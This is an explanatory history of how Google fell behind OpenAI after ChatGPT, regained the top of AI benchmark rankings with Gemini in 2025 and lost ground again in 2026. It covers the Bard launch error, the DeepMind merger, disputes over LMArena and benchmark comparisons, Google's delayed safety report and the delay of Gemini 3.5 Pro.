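# How Google fell behind in AI after ChatGPT, regained the lead, and lost and contested it again

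## The code red, Bard and the merger of Google's AI labs, 2022 to 2023

Google, the American search company owned by Alphabet, is one of the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its researchers invented the design behind nearly all modern chatbots, but a much smaller company, OpenAI, released the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. Google then spent more than two years catching up, reached the top of the rankings in 2025, fell behind again in 2026 and partly caught up that autumn. When ChatGPT appeared, Sundar Pichai was chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the London lab DeepMind, took charge of Google's main AI research unit five months later.

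### Language models and Google's part in them

A language model is a program that predicts text. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, describe it as a "prediction engine" that, given a prompt, selects one word at a time from the words likely to come next, with some leeway so that the answers do not become dull. The model learns to do this in pre-training, the first and largest stage of its training, when developers run it over an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. This produces a base model, which further training turns into a usable chatbot. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train it towards the kind of answer people prefer.

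The frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time, and a company's flagship is its most capable general model. Testers judge who is at the frontier using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A model can lead on one benchmark and trail on another, so "ahead" and "behind" depend partly on the benchmark.

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the "T" in ChatGPT and the design that made current language models possible. Earlier systems mostly processed a sentence word by word, carrying a running summary forward. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another and calculates how much each should count in interpreting the others. These comparisons can run at the same time during training, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips and train far larger models.

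In April 2026, Pichai disputed the popular account that Google invented the transformer and then didn't use it. He was speaking on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said the researchers had wanted to improve machine translation, and that Google immediately used the transformer in its search engine. Two transformer models, BERT and MUM, helped the engine interpret queries and web pages, and Pichai credited them with some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. Users had no reason to notice the models behind the better results.

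Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), which it presented in 2021 and tested internally. LaMDA became famous in 2022 because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that it was sentient. Pichai rejected the idea on stage that September, Robison (2022) reported in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant*. By then Google had let outsiders try a constrained version of LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Pichai described the internal system on Cheeky Pint as an early version of ChatGPT.

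### Why Google held LaMDA back

At an all-hands meeting in December 2022, within about two weeks of ChatGPT's release, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup", according to a CNBC report cited by Entrepreneur. Gizmodo reported that Dean and Pichai argued that a startup has little to lose if its chatbot produces hateful or false text, while the same text from Google could damage people's trust in its other products. Dean acknowledged that chatbots answered "a need that people seem to have" before he turned to their problems, according to 9to5Google (2022).

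Pichai's later explanations put more weight on the state of the product. In October 2025, at Salesforce's annual Dreamforce conference, he said that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later "in a different world". He said the chatbot still had many issues and people would not have accepted it from Google, NDTV reported. He also said that ChatGPT's launch had excited him, "because I knew the window had shifted".

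He was more specific on Cheeky Pint six months later. He said Google had no complete version of LaMDA that had gone through RLHF, and the version he saw was "a lot more toxic", too toxic for the company to release. Years of measuring search quality had also raised Google's standard for what it would release. His third reason was that "maybe there was a signal we were missing." OpenAI's models were also used for programming, through Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub, and each new generation may have shown a clearer improvement in code than in ordinary language.

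The reputational argument is the best documented of these, because Dean made it to staff at the time. The point about toxic output also fits what The New York Times found in Google's internal documents that month. But Pichai was explaining his own decision, and the timing complicates his account. Google announced a public chatbot 68 days after ChatGPT came out, and built it on a small version of LaMDA. Some of those weeks no doubt went into making the model safer. But since Google could do this in ten weeks, it had probably lacked a reason to hurry as much as it had lacked technology. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google risked less by releasing its own and more by waiting.

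Meyer (2023), in *Google's search dominance made it complacent*, attributes the company's reluctance partly to a wish to keep search reliable and safe, but also to organisational inertia. Google had held 90% or more of the world search market for over a decade. Its employees were astonished when Samsung was reportedly considering a switch to Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, a contract worth about $3 billion a year. The two explanations are compatible, because a firm with a dominant product has more reputation to protect and less pressure to take risks with it.

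### The code red

On 21 December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had responded to ChatGPT with a "code red". The newspaper had obtained internal memos and audio from a meeting. According to ITPro's summary of the report, *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*, Pichai had reassigned teams in research, trust and safety and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products in time for a major conference in May 2023. Managers also told employees to build image generators comparable to OpenAI's DALL-E.

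The trust and safety teams are the surprising entry on that list, because they normally keep harmful material out of products. One executive warned at the meeting that such systems "can make stuff up", and others discussed limiting prototypes to 500,000 users and warning them about false or offensive output. But an executive also pointed out that smaller organisations had fewer concerns about releasing these tools. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), Google was considering early releases to limited numbers of users under lower trust and safety standards. This was a change from the position Dean had defended earlier that month.

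Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had stepped away from daily management in 2019 but remained on Alphabet's board. Tabahriti, citing another New York Times article, reported in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that Pichai called on them and that they held several meetings with executives in December 2022. They reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search.

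It is not entirely clear who declared the code red. Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase himself, though Meyer noted that he did not deny that a code red had happened. The reassignment of teams matters more than the label, and the newspaper's account of it drew on internal memos and audio from a meeting.

*ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, an article in The Decoder, relays an early 2023 Bloomberg report on Google's response to the emergency. Google was to add generative AI (software that produces text, images or other media) to every major service with more than a billion users within months. Pichai was working on individual features like a product manager. "We're throwing spaghetti at the wall," one employee said. Others were glad to be building products at last after years of pure research. But a Google spokesperson said the company had mainly encouraged employees to test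 its AI products internally and that most staff were spending no extra time on AI.

### The launch of Bard

Pichai had told investors on an earnings call that Google would release its latest language technology "very soon". The following week he announced a chatbot (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). He introduced it as Bard in a blog post on 6 February 2023 (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Only "trusted testers" could use it at first, and Google planned to open it to the public within weeks. Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, not the strongest model Google could build. Pichai explained that the much smaller model needed far less computing power, so Google could serve more people and collect more feedback.

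Pichai's post suggested using Bard to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old, and a short promotional animation showed Bard doing so. One of its answers credited the telescope with the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such image in 2004, and the James Webb telescope didn't launch until 2021. A Google search would have exposed the mistake, but nobody at Google caught it before publication.

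Reuters reported the error on Wednesday 8 February, shortly before Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9% that day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*). At midday the shares stood near $99, down from $108 at Tuesday's close (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*).

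Reuters attributed the $100 billion loss to both the inaccurate answer about a telescope and an event that "failed to dazzle", while that headline suggests the answer alone caused it. On Tuesday Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had shown a version of Bing with ChatGPT's functions built in, and had already released it to the public. On Wednesday Google did not explain how or when Bard would become part of its main search service. Investors also had a weak quarter in mind, as advertisers had been cutting their spending.

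The error and the event happened on the same morning, so the share price cannot show how much each contributed. Comments from investors and analysts to Reuters point mainly to competition. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management, which owned shares in both companies, said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's core business, though he thought Bing was still far behind. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Google had been slow to bring the technology into search, then scrambled for weeks to catch up and rushed the announcement as a result. Microsoft's shares rose by around 3%, which also fits a worry about competition in search. On this reading, the mistake hurt because it seemed to confirm what investors already feared. Google's spokesperson said the answer showed the importance of the rigorous testing that was to begin that week.

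The launch also hurt morale. At an all-hands meeting on 2 March, employees questioned Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, about the company's plans for AI and search (Mollman, 2023). Mollman described February's demonstration as "demoralizing".

Google let people in the United States and the United Kingdom sign up for Bard on 21 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT. Hsiao and Collins, the two vice-presidents who announced the opening, called Bard an "early experiment" and a complement to search. Google limited the length of conversations to keep the model on topic, offered several drafts of each answer and added a button that led to an ordinary Google search. The announcement also disclosed another of Bard's mistakes, a wrong scientific name for a houseplant.

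In April, Bloomberg reported, based on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that staff who tried Bard before its release had found some of its advice dangerous, including its answers about landing a plane and scuba diving. According to the report, members of the team that reviewed AI risks concluded that Bard was not ready, but their manager, Jen Gennai, overruled their evaluation. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. In both accounts, reviewers raised objections and more senior people decided to launch anyway. The dispute is over whether that decision breached the safety process or followed it.

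CBS News reporting from the same weeks shows that the reviewers had reason to worry about accuracy. In *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, the Google executive James Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote a short essay and recommended five books. CBS checked days later and found that none of the books existed. It also reported that a few employees had resigned, some because they thought Google was releasing AI too slowly and others because they thought it was doing so too fast.

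### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

The structural problem behind Bard was that Google had two leading AI laboratories. Google Brain started inside the company in California in 2011 and worked closely with its engineers and products. Its researchers were largely responsible for the transformer. Hassabis and his colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind's stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad mental abilities of a person. It became known for reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and for scientific work such as predicting the shapes of proteins.

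DeepMind was also more independent of its owner than an ordinary department would be. It had its own name and chief executive, and its headquarters were in another country. Its leaders negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have given them more autonomy, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting it.

On 20 April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*, presented the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, so the leader of Google's central AI effort now came from the lab that had sought independence from the company. DeepMind lost much of its separateness in the merger and kept the rest until 2026.

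*Announcing Google DeepMind* (Hassabis, 2023), a published note to staff, set out the other posts. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, would lead a new scientific board to oversee the direction of research. Zoubin Ghahramani, who came from the Brain side, joined the research leadership under Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins, one of the two executives who had opened Bard to the public, became vice-president of product. Dean became chief scientist for Google as a whole and reported to Pichai, who first asked him to work with the new unit on a series of powerful models that could handle images and other media as well as text, a project that became Gemini.

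Hassabis wrote that the unit needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and "simplify the way we make decisions". He also wanted to combine both labs' talent with Google's computing power. Developers need both to make a frontier model, because pre-training is a single computation that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months and requires people who can design the model, prepare the data and keep the machines running. Brain and DeepMind had each trained large language models, so Google was paying for much of this work twice and splitting its chips between the two labs' models.

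In his Bard announcement, Pichai wrote that the scale of the largest AI computations was doubling every six months. At that rate, if a company splits its chips evenly between two labs, each lab is one doubling, or about half a year, behind a rival that has the same total and trains a single model. This is a rough estimate, because progress depends on more than computing power and two labs may find ideas that one would miss. But it shows why separate teams, which made sense for open-ended research, had become a disadvantage in a race to build one product.

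Pichai later described the merger as part of a wider reorganisation. He told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in May 2026 that Google had the technology in 2022 but could not move quickly enough (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). He compared joining the two labs to telling Stanford and MIT to form one department. He also set up and ran weekly reviews that every AI product had to go through before release. In *Building for our AI future*, published in April 2024, Pichai wrote that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models" and that unified infrastructure teams had made it easier to decide who received computing power. Pichai was judging his own decision, and there is no way to test how Google would have done in 2023 with two separate labs.

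According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, Hassabis called the competition "ferocious" and said that colleagues with 20 or 30 years in the industry had never known anything so intense. By then he was speaking to Pichai every day. The combined unit released its first Gemini model in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger.

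## From the first Gemini to the top of the rankings, 2023 to 2025

Google announced the first Gemini on 6 December 2023 and said it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-4. The main evidence was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Critics soon pointed out that the models had been tested differently. Gemini wrote 32 worked answers to each question, and Google counted the most common one if enough of them agreed. GPT-4 saw five sample questions and answered once. Google's technical report also included results for both models under the same conditions. GPT-4 led 86.4% to 83.7% with five sample questions, and Gemini led 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 answers.

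Gemini 1.5 followed in February 2024. Its context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, reached one million tokens (words or pieces of words), at least five times what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models then accepted. But that year the public heard more about Google's mistakes. Goldman (2025) recalled in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Gemini produced historically inaccurate images, for which Google admitted it had "missed the mark", and that the AI summaries in Google's search engine told people to eat glue and rocks.

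### How the rankings work

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as an academic project. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A plain win rate would flatter a model that had faced weak opponents, so LMArena uses a statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, to find the set of ratings that best predicts all the votes. The ratings look like the Elo ratings of chess players. If one model is rated d points above another, its expected share of wins against it is

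1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a lead of 40 points, the exponent is −0.1, 10^(−0.1) is about 0.79, and 1/1.79 is about 0.56. The higher-rated model should therefore win about 56% of comparisons, with voters preferring its rival's answer in the other 44%.

The firm Artificial Analysis produces its Intelligence Index by running models on a set of benchmarks and averaging the scores, without using votes. The version in use in November 2025 had ten benchmarks, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and the use of tools. The firm occasionally changes the set, so scores from different versions are hardly comparable.

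### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a "thinking" model that generates reasoning before it answers. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) attributed the model's performance to a "significantly enhanced base model" and improved post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Google gave few details of either.

Gemini 2.5 Pro went straight to first place on LMArena with a lead of nearly 40 points (Buntz, 2025). Soon afterwards, *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* reported its score as 1437, ahead of an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 1406. The model also scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by hundreds of subject experts. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best rival in Google's table, scored 14.0%. Fast Company Middle East noted that OpenAI's Deep Research, which can search the web, had scored higher.

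Gemini 2.5 Pro was weaker at coding. It scored 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. The benchmark tests whether a model can fix real software faults through agentic coding, which means planning, running tools and correcting its own work over many steps. Buntz also listed o3-mini ahead of Gemini on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and GPT-4.5 ahead on short factual questions, by 62.5% to 52.9%. Overall, Gemini beat its main rivals on seven of 12 benchmarks.

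Gemini 2.5 Pro soon lost its lead on the exam-style tests. By May, Google DeepMind's own table showed OpenAI's o3 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, by 20.3% to 17.8%, and slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A later Google DeepMind table showed an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro back in the lead on both, with 21.6% and 86.4%. Google reported that the update also raised the model's LMArena rating by 24 points to 1470. In May Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens for prompts of ordinary length, while OpenAI charged $10 for o3, so Google could compete on price even where the scores were nearly equal.

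### Gemini 3 Pro

Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025 and gave Google a broader lead. The table compares both models' results with those of the best rival at the time. Except on LMArena, the rivals are taken from Google's comparisons, which left out some competitors. The March LMArena ratings are from soon after the earlier model's launch.

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Best listed rival | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Best listed rival |
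|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 1437 | GPT-4o, 1406 | 1501 | Grok 4.1, 1483 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 18.8% | o3-mini, 14.0% | 37.5% | GPT-5.1, 26.5% |
| GPQA Diamond, single attempt | 84.0% | Grok 3 Beta, 80.2% | 91.9% | GPT-5.1, 88.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | not in the launch comparison | – | 31.1% | GPT-5.1, 17.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 70.3% | 76.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% |

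The result on ARC-AGI-2 is the most impressive. Its visual puzzles require a model to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, so memorised knowledge helps little. The ARC Prize organisation verified the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 4.9%. Pichai reported in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that Deep Think, a slower mode Google was still testing, scored 45.1% when it could run code.

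On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro came third among the three companies' models in Google DeepMind's table, behind Claude and GPT-5.1, which scored 76.3%. It trailed Claude by five of the benchmark's 500 tasks, too few to say much about which model was better at programming. Gemini 3 Pro led by 54.2% to 47.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models work through a computer's command line. Google had largely closed the gap in coding but had no clear lead.

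Independent rankings put Google first, but by less than the exam scores might suggest. Gemini 3 Pro's 18-point lead over xAI's Grok 4.1 on LMArena implies that it would win about 53% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis put Gemini 3 Pro three points above GPT-5.1 on its index, and The Decoder ran the headline *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race*. Anthropic took back several first places about a week later.

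### Criticism of LMArena

Google relied heavily on LMArena in its announcements. In his Gemini 3 post, Pichai wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro had topped the leaderboard for more than six months. Yet *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) had argued in April that the ranking favoured a few large companies. The study covered about two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer with models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this interest.

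Part of the criticism concerned private testing. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon could try several unreleased versions on LMArena and choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If a company submits many equally good versions, some will score higher by luck, so publishing only the highest scorer inflates its rating.

They also objected to unequal access to data. By their estimate, Google's models received 19.2% of all the data from LMArena and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose developers let others download them, together received 29.7%. A company can use this data to train its models to give answers that the site's visitors like. In one experiment, the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

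LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It said that LMArena's testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity. By LMArena's calculation, choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The response also pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as the judge, so a gain there may not carry over to human voters. LMArena did agree to mark some new scores as provisional until more votes came in. The programmer Simon Willison said an early LMArena reply had not addressed the main problem, which was that companies could test dozens of models and hide all but the best result.

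If LMArena is right that private testing adds 11 points, it cannot explain all of Google's 40-point lead in March 2025. The remaining 29 points still give an expected win share of 54%. The 18-point lead in November is less secure because the same adjustment leaves only 7 points, although Google's rivals could also test privately. Unequal access to data is harder to dismiss, because more votes do not correct for a model that has learned the voters' tastes. Tests without voters, above all ARC-AGI-2, are therefore better evidence of Google's progress.

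### The missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's limits and the safety tests its developer has run. Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in July 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House commitments called for reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. On 2 April Google DeepMind told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming".

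Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, three weeks after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called its safety information "meager". According to Fortune, Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) stated that the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. Google published that report in late June.

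Google and its critics disagreed about what counts as a release. Google called the March model experimental and the April one a preview, but paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, and Google advertised its first place on LMArena. It is hard to see why a model that was ready for that comparison was too unfinished for a safety report. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and asked Google to treat public access as deployment (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

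Google handled Gemini 3 differently. In the launch post, it pointed readers to a model card and named outside testers, including the British institute and the firm Apollo. It also held back Deep Think for further safety evaluation.

### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release had alarmed Google, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own. Goldman, citing The Information, reported that Altman told staff to put more resources into improving ChatGPT and said he would delay other projects, including advertising. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote. In a memo the week before, he had warned of "rough vibes" as Google recovered. He also said that the following week OpenAI would release a reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

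Altman's memo is good evidence that OpenAI took Gemini 3 seriously as a competitor, but not that Google had won over ChatGPT's users. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app. Since some monthly users don't open an app every week, ChatGPT's lead was larger than the 150 million difference between those figures.

### How Google's leaders explained the recovery

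Hassabis started with research, saying in a Davos interview that Google Brain and DeepMind didn't get enough credit. He said about 90% of the modern AI industry rested on technology or discoveries from one of the two, and that Google still had "the deepest and broadest research bench". The interview appeared in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) on 11 February. On the podcast 20VC in April, he made a similar claim about 90% of the breakthroughs, this time including Google Research. That figure can't be checked without an agreed list of breakthroughs. The Next Web found the claim broadly consistent with the record on the transformer and deep reinforcement learning, but called the exact proportion a matter of interpretation.

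Even if the figure is right, it cannot explain the recovery by itself. Google had already made most of those discoveries by 2022, when it was unprepared for ChatGPT, and it had published the transformer for everyone to use. Hassabis gave a more specific argument in May 2025, when he said that Gemini's developers had designed it from the start to handle images and other media as well as text. "That made it harder at the start," he said, according to VentureBeat, but Google was now benefiting. The scores six months later fit this well. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 3 Pro scored 87.6% on questions about videos, against 80.4% for GPT-5.1, and 72.7% on understanding computer screens, against 36.2% for the best rival.

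Hassabis also credited the merger, which had ended the division of Google's chips between two labs. He told Fortune that rebuilding the company's systems so that new models could quickly reach its products took "a year, 18 months". That timetable fits the improvement in 2025. But in the same period, Brin also returned to hands-on work on Gemini and recommended 60-hour weeks in a February 2025 memo (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). The merger probably helped, but more pressure and longer hours may have helped too.

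Pichai emphasised what Google calls its full stack, meaning its ownership of every layer from chips and data centres to models and products. Google designs its own chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and also rents them to customers. It trained Gemini 3 Pro entirely on TPUs, according to Beebom's *Gemini 3 Pro Outranks All Frontier AI Models*, so it could reach the frontier without Nvidia's processors. On the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Pichai said Google had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over the year, which he credited to improvements to the models and better use of the machines (Pichai (2026), in *Q4 earnings call*).

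The full stack also let Google reach users quickly. Gemini 3 was the first Gemini model to reach Google Search on launch day, and the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users by the end of the year. The evidence from 2025 is therefore strong that the full stack helped Google with cost and distribution, but weaker that it improved the models, since OpenAI and Anthropic stayed close to Google, and slightly ahead on SWE-bench Verified, without a comparable range of chips and products.

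Hassabis told The Guardian in August 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI "in the lab for longer" and do more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins (Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025)). In April 2026 he explained to Abram, in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, that AGI would ideally have been built through an international scientific effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if that took a decade or two longer, with specialised systems delivering benefits in the meantime.

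In the same conversation he said that Google had "fairly equivalent systems" when ChatGPT came out, but that their builders were so aware of the flaws that they underestimated how useful people would find the systems. He also saw an advantage in moving faster, because millions of users expose weaknesses that a company's own testers miss.

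## Google falls behind again and changes DeepMind's leadership, December 2025 to August 2026

Gemini 3 Pro was alone in first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for 23 days. On 11 December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which tied with it at 73 points, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. Cai wrote in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, published by Reuters in August 2026, that Google "quickly fell behind again", but a Google model was still tied for first on the index in April 2026.

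### How long the lead lasted

| Date | What changed | Top of the index | Google's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | first, by three points |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 73 | tied for first |
| January 2026 | Artificial Analysis changes the tests | GPT-5.2, 50 | third, 48 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | five points behind |
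| 19 February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | first, by four points |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, 57 | tied for first |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, 60 | three points behind |

Both accounts are right, but they describe different models. Gemini 3 Pro lost its lead within weeks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro regained first place in February and held it, alone or jointly, for nine weeks.

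The January change altered what the index measured. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that the new version gave equal weight to agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. The tests were also harder, so the top score fell from 73 to 50. When Opus 4.6 came out, GPT-5.2 was the model it had to beat, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026).

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview clearly returned Google to first place. It led six of the ten tests, and running all ten cost $892, less than half as much as with Opus 4.6 (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026)). The exact scores in the April tie were 57.3 for Anthropic, 57.2 for Google and 56.8 for OpenAI, with a margin of error of one point either way (Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026)). The tie ended a week later, when GPT-5.5 moved three points ahead (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5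 is the new leading AI model* (2026)).

A second index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is less favourable to Google. It combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Gemini 3 Pro set a record of 153.1, and GPT-5.2 Pro beat it with 155.1 on 11 December. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.6 but never held the record, because OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released two weeks earlier, scored 156.2. The margins of error for those two models overlap, so their order is uncertain.

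By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Google's short lead, which ended in December 2025, was therefore normal. Google was hurt by having no new flagship model after April 2026 with which to regain first place.

### Why agentic coding mattered

An agentic coding task can take dozens of editing, testing and correcting steps, so small differences in reliability add up. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it finishes a 50-step task about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 98% per step, it finishes only 36% of the time. Real agents repair some mistakes, but two models can still look alike on short questions and differ greatly on long jobs.

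Google's results in early 2026 followed this pattern. In February, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis's coding tests, including a narrow lead on one where models work through a command line. But it trailed four models, including one from the Chinese company Z.ai, on GDPval-AA, which tests models on work from 44 occupations using a command line and a web browser. In mid-April, Google still led on graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam. By late April, Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini was about 470 rating points behind GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA. On the usual Elo scale, that means judges would prefer Gemini's work to GPT-5.5's in only about 6% of comparisons.

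Google's weakness in coding tools also hurt its business with customers who weren't programmers. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling of DeepMind*, explained that the technology behind coding tools had become the basis of products for everyone else. Anthropic, for example, used the technology behind its programming tool Claude Code to build Cowork, which organises files and drafts documents for people who don't write code. A company with a weak coding agent therefore also had a weak starting point for office software.

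The gap could also slow Google's research. A model that writes and tests code reliably can run AI experiments, so a lab with better agents may build its next model sooner. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, held no executive title, but according to one of Cai's sources, he used his influence to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can improve itself without human intervention. In April, as Anthropic moved ahead with a preview of its Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster.

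### The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

At I/O, its developer conference, in May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its smaller and cheaper models, instead of the new flagship many people had expected in answer to its rivals. Sundar Pichai said on stage that Gemini 3.5 Pro would follow the next month. Buntz (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scores within two points of Anthropic's flagship*, reported that Flash scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and was priced at roughly a third of Opus 4.7. That was a strong score for a cheap model, but two points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from February.

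Google didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. Late that month it changed Gemini's training data, hoping to improve the model's coding, but the results were disappointing, according to a Bloomberg report based on ten current and former employees and summarised in The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google then missed a mid-July release date, and the model was still unreleased in August.

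Google kept releasing Flash models in the meantime. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released on 21 July, took half as long per task as its predecessor but scored the same 50 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). The older model's score had fallen from 55 because Artificial Analysis changed its index again in June. A product manager at the design company Figma praised the speed and quality of 3.5 Flash, but the head of Platzi, an education company, told Bloomberg that it was slower and more expensive than the previous version and that his team had moved to Anthropic.

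Micah Hill-Smith, the chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that by August Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Part of the fall came from the June revision, after which three tests of agents made up half the score (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google did better on Epoch AI's scores, where its best model was about level with the latest from Meta and xAI. But that model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was 7.9 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so Google was nearly seven months behind.

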